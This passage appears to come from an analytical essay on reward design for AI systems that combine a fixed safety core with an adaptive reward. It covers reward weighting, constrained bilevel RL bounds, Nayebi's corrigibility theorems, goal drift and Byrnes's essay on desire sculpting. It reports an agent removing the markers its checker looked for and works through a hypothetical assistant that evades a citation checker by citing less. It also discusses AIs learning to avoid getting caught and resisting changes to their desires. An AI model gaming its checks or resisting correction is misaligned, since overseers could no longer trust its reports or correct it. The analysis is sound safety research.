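An adaptive reward of 20 then adds only about 3 to the total, while a core score of −10 subtracts about 22,000. But a minor violation with a core score of −1 subtracts only 1.7, which an adaptive reward of 4.6 would offset. In a small simulated task, an agent carrying bottles that break if dropped learned faster with this function than with a thresholded ranking.

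### What happens to the weights in training

Language-model training adds a complication because common methods compare a group of outputs and rescale their rewards. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a model trained with five rewards to suggest follow-up edits to images. The method puts the rewards on the same scale within a group of eight outputs before adding them, so that a reward with large numbers cannot outweigh the others. This would keep the research assistant's adaptive reward from outweighing the core as the adaptive reward's range grows. But if all eight reports violate the core, the penalty cancels out and the adaptive reward alone determines which of them are reinforced.

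Adding the terms first and rescaling afterwards means that changing one weight also changes the influence of the others. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a method that gives the reward and each constraint a share of a fixed total weight. Suppose the adaptive reward, a rule on citations and a rule against copying each start with a third. If the company quadruples the weight on citations relative to the other two, the citation rule's share rises to two thirds and the others fall to one sixth each, so the rule against copying loses half its weight.

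Even well-chosen weights may not produce the intended balance. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that developers have to tune the weights by hand and that one reward component can dominate training. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly, and found that with equal weights a model often pursued the easier goal at the expense of the harder one. A gate that gave the reward for brevity only if the answer was correct worked better.

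For the research assistant, a gate could give a reward of $1 + A$ if a report respects the core and 0 if it doesn't. No adaptive reward could make a violating report score higher than an honest one. But the gate ensures this only for individual reports, and training maximises the average reward over many. If the adaptive rewards in the table also hold for honest reports, the mostly careful policy averages 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and the careful policy averages 9, so training would still favour a few violations.

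### A fixed limit inside a two-level design

Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, add a constraint to a two-level design. One application is constrained reward design. The designers supply a task reward $r_0$ and a safety requirement $J_c \ge 0$, and neither changes. The outer loop adjusts only an added term $\Delta r_x$:

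$$\max_x \; J_{r_0}(\theta_x) - \kappa\|x\|^2, \qquad \theta_x \approx \arg\max_\theta \big\{ J_{r_0 + \Delta r_x}(\theta) \;:\; J_c(\theta) \ge 0 \big\}$$

Here $J$ is an expected discounted total, $\theta_x$ is the policy that training produces with the adjusted reward, and the term with $\kappa$ discourages needlessly large adjustments.

The proof covers every reward that the outer loop might choose. Whichever it picks, the policy falls short of the safety requirement, on average over training runs, by no more than

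$$C_{\text{sl}}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}} + \frac{C_c}{\sqrt{K}}$$

$K$ is the number of training steps, and $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ measures how poorly the chosen kind of policy can represent what training needs it to learn. Quadrupling $K$ halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The guarantee is useful for bounded adaptivity because a badly chosen reward can waste the training but cannot make violations worse than the bound. A single run may still do worse than the average.

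The result for the outer loop is weaker, because the loop is only shown to find a reward that small changes would barely improve, which may be far from the best one. The bound on the number of interactions with the environment also grows as $\epsilon^{-8}$, so halving the error at both levels multiplies the bound by about 256.

The constraint needs a cap on the adaptive reward too. Saxena and Aggarwal assume that the reward never exceeds a bound $R$ in size, and set the ceiling on the price of violations to at least

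$$\frac{4R}{(1-\gamma)\,c}$$

where $c$ is a margin by which some policy can always beat the requirement. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.5, the ceiling is 80 when $R$ is 1 and 1,600 when $R$ is 20. If the reward grew to 20 while the ceiling stayed at 80, the proof would no longer apply, and the price might stop rising before it deterred violations.

The designers also have to choose to keep the requirement fixed, because the same theorems cover systems in which the outer loop learns the constraint too. In those systems, the theorems guarantee only that the policy roughly obeys whatever constraint the loop learned, so they give no protection if the loop weakens that constraint.

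### Nayebi's ranked safety objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a specific core, intended to make an agent corrigible. It ranks five objectives:

1. Propose an action and wait for a person to approve it.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid actions that change how well a range of other goals could be met.
5. Do the task, for a reward between $-B$ and $B$.

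The ranking is really a weighted sum, $\alpha_1 U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5 U_5$, with gaps between the weights that are wide enough to make the higher objectives win:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

The last condition depends on $c_{\min}$, the smallest penalty the agent can incur under the fourth objective. If $B$ and the size of that penalty are both 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet all the conditions.

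Theorem 1 covers a single decision. If a policy sometimes acts without approval, changing it to wait instead raises its score on the first objective from −1 to +1, which adds 14 to the weighted sum. In the worst case, the change also subtracts 8 for truthfulness, 3 for impact and 2 for the task, or 13 in total. Waiting is therefore always better, and similar swaps rule out lying and avoidable impact. If the task reward grows until $B$ is 20, the possible loss rises to 51 and the argument fails. As with any other weighted sum, the order of priorities holds only while something keeps the task reward within its range.

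Theorem 2 allows for errors. Suppose the agent's planning falls short of the best possible by 0.01 and its learned version of the total score is never wrong by more than 0.01. With the weights above, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most about 12%. Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as mean-squared error, which is an average of squared errors, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every possible situation, as does Tětek and colleagues' bound for wrong utility functions.

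The guarantee for agents that act over many rounds is much narrower. Such an agent can weigh a violation now against later rewards, including those for obedience. For example, it might disobey once to reach a position where it could collect the reward for waiting in many later rounds. To rule this out, the proof requires that the gain from obeying in one round exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds by disobeying. Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights cannot achieve this once the discount factor reaches ½, and suggests clipping the rewards.

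Clipping every round's reward to the same range doesn't seem to be enough. If each round's total lies between $-M$ and $M$, obeying now can gain at most $2M$. The discounted reward from later rounds can differ by up to $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $2M$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is ½ or more, and $18M$ when it is 0.9. Practical agents usually need discount factors near 1 because they plan far ahead, so this proof does not yet cover them.

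Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. If a person approves everything, a perfectly obedient agent can still do harm. Nayebi further proves that when an attacker may have altered an agent's code, no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Someone could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if a certain program finishes running, and no algorithm can predict, for every program, whether it will finish. This result doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, and Nayebi shows that checking over a limited number of steps is feasible.

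To apply the ranking to a language model, developers would need a program that scores each objective. Nayebi suggests, for example, measuring truthfulness by checking the model's statements against retrieved documents. The third-ranked objective in the theorem would then be the checker's score, even if that score is sometimes wrong about what is true.

### How a core can change while its text stays the same

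The adaptive part can affect what the core's checks cover. No experiment has tested this on a research assistant, but a hypothetical case shows how it could happen. Suppose the core requires every citation to support the claim beside it. The assistant writes a report with 20 claims and a citation for each, and 4 of the citations are wrong. It then adds a style criterion against cluttering the text with references. After more training, it cites sources for only the 10 claims that are easiest to support. The checker finds no errors because those 10 citations are correct, and it doesn't check the 10 claims that have no citation.

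The same mechanism appeared in practice in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agent left the checking code alone but removed the markers that the code looked for. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) argues that a system with some fixed parts and some highly adaptable ones will often use the adaptable parts to get around the fixed ones.

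The company could extend the core so that every factual claim needs a citation to a reliable source. This closes one gap but makes the core depend more on words such as "factual" and "reliable", whose meaning to the model can change as it learns. Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, call this representation drift. Their everyday example is a person who decides that cows count as pets and so deserve the same protection. The person's rule about pets hasn't changed, but it now covers more animals. Even a precise goal may not be safe from drift. An agent told to make diamonds, defined by an arrangement of carbon atoms, might misapply the definition once it has learned about quarks.

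In the same invented case, suppose the company retrains the citation checker along with the assistant. Over several months, both read thousands of machine-written summary sites that agree with one another, and the checker begins to accept them as reliable. Freezing the checker would prevent this, but the frozen checker would have no information about journals founded later. The company could instead let the checker learn and test it after each update on a fixed set of sources that people have already judged. This acceptance test would catch drift in how the checker treats familiar kinds of source, but would reveal little about how it treats new kinds, where it has to use its own judgement.

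Herd and colleagues argue that preventing one kind of change in a system's goals tends to make another worse. People acquire new motives by association, as when money becomes desirable because of what it buys. Hardwiring the goal is the obvious way to stop a system's motives from drifting like this, but it also removes a protection that people have when their beliefs change. A Christian who loses their faith will often go on helping the poor, because helping has come to matter to them in its own right. A system with one hardwired goal has no other motives, so a shift in how it understands that goal changes everything it does. Having the system check its interpretation with people helps somewhat, but an instruction such as "check with me before you do anything I might not like" also needs interpreting.

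Someone also has to decide where the core ends. Suppose the assistant proposes a criterion that favours smooth, uninterrupted prose. This looks like a style change, which the assistant is allowed to make, but it also discourages citations, which are part of the core. If the assistant classifies its own proposals, it effectively decides where the boundary is. The company could instead test each proposal and treat any that lowers citation scores on a test set as a change to the core. This is safer than relying on the proposal's label, but it would have missed the criterion against cluttered text, because that criterion raised the score.

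### Should the core be fixed at all?

The case for locking an AI system's goals starts with how easily people's goals change. Herd and colleagues observe that people take up stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry, and that some people who oppose drugs later use them. Nobody would want a powerful system to be as changeable. Herd and colleagues describe hardwired goals as the first and most common proposal in the AI safety literature, although they themselves favour a motivation system more like the human one. A locked goal also lets people judge each new version of a system by the same standard.

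The blogger nostalgebraist asked in a 2022 essay why anyone assumes that an advanced AI would pursue a fixed goal, when people are generally intelligent and don't seem to. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process*, a workshop paper from the same year, argues that there is a substantial probability that such systems' aims would change fundamentally over their lifetimes. In that case, it says, designers should build a "meta-function" that guides the changing aims towards a stable state in which the system behaves as people want, rather than try to choose the right aims in advance.

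Goertzel doubts that anyone can lock a goal into a system with human-level abilities, because the system could ask, bribe or bargain with others to change the parts it can't change itself. He also thinks human values are too ambiguous, and shift too much, for an exact copy of them to make a coherent goal. He proposes guiding such a system with metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. One kind aims to keep goals stable. The other aims at "moderated goal evolution", in which goals may keep changing but only gradually.

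The mathematics for goal stability comes from the contraction mapping theorem. Let $F$ be one round of self-modification, applied to a description of the system, and let $d$ measure how far apart two descriptions are. If there is a number $c$ below 1 such that

$$d\big(F(x), F(y)\big) \le c\, d(x,y)$$

for all $x$ and $y$, then repeated modification settles on a single fixed point. Each change is at most $c$ times as large as the last. If $c$ is 0.8 and the first change has size 1, all the changes together can add up to no more than 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5.

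The theorem guarantees that the system converges, but it may converge on a goal that nobody wants, and the end point doesn't depend on where the system started. A limit on the pace of change gives even less protection over time, because small permitted changes can add up without end, just as small permitted losses can. Goertzel's most flexible versions also let the system revise the measure $d$, so it could come to count a large change as a small one. He describes the treatment as semi-formal, with proofs only sketched, and he doesn't expect a complete solution.

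The two sides are more similar than they seem. In Goertzel's simplest version, the system tries to keep its metagoal constant, and the meta-function in *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* has a similar role. Both proposals fix the rule for revising the goal instead of the goal itself. That rule would be vulnerable to the same problems as the citation criterion. A system that must change its goals "only gradually" needs a concept of gradual change, which can also drift.

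Much of the disagreement also depends on who is barred from changing the core. Human values are unclear and still developing, which is a good reason to let people revise the core but a much weaker reason to let the system revise it, since a company can stop the assistant from changing the citation criterion and still rewrite it every year. Goertzel's worry about bribes and bargaining also applies to this arrangement, so the company would need to base its revisions on evidence that the assistant hadn't selected.

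### Updating too much and too little

Developers who train a system also have to decide when its motives should stop changing. Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, considers a future AI that works somewhat like a brain. One learning process improves its understanding of the world, and another adjusts its desires to match a reward function more and more closely. Since every reward function contains mistakes, an AI whose desires match its reward function too closely will exploit those mistakes. An obvious remedy is to stop adjusting the AI's desires at some point but let it keep learning about the world.

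Stopping after a set time is too crude, because the AI may learn the wrong desire first. Byrnes expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before it learns "don't be misleading", since people show annoyance only when they notice they have been misled. If so, no early stopping point would capture the better motive.

Stopping also creates problems. The desires that remain may depend on accidents of training, such as the order of the examples or even a random number. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with deciding what a frozen desire means in circumstances the AI has never met. When people ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, they consult their own sense of what is good. An AI that has only learned the phrase has to extrapolate from loose associations, and might do so in ways that people would find obviously wrong.

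A commenter on the essay doubted this, because models like Claude already reason in detail about unusual moral cases. The commenter also thought that people, like models, learn much of their morality from culture, and noted that for most of history few people objected to slavery even when they saw it every day. Byrnes thinks success on strange cases proves little, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. This is a fair reason to doubt the tests, but it doesn't show that models will fail on truly new cases. The slavery example also weakens the idea that human instincts extend reliably to new situations.

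A system may also try to keep its own desires from changing. Byrnes compares this to a person refusing to try cigarettes for fear of coming to want them. Designers would want that caution only in a system with good desires. He thinks most advanced systems would resist changes to their desires by default, but that this isn't inevitable, since people often welcome the ways age changes them.

Byrnes offers no solution, but he describes a more selective pause. He suggests that the human brain adjusts its sense of how to treat others mainly when other people are physically present, so people don't unlearn compassion during the hours when they could hurt an absent friend without consequences for themselves. This is a hypothesis about the brain, and nobody has shown that such a pause would work in an AI system.

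A company could try something similar with the research assistant, updating its citation habits only on reports that a person had checked against the sources and letting the rest of its training affect only coverage and style. The assistant would then have fewer chances to learn that an unsupported claim usually goes unnoticed. Keeping the two apart would be difficult, because training on style could still change how the assistant cites.
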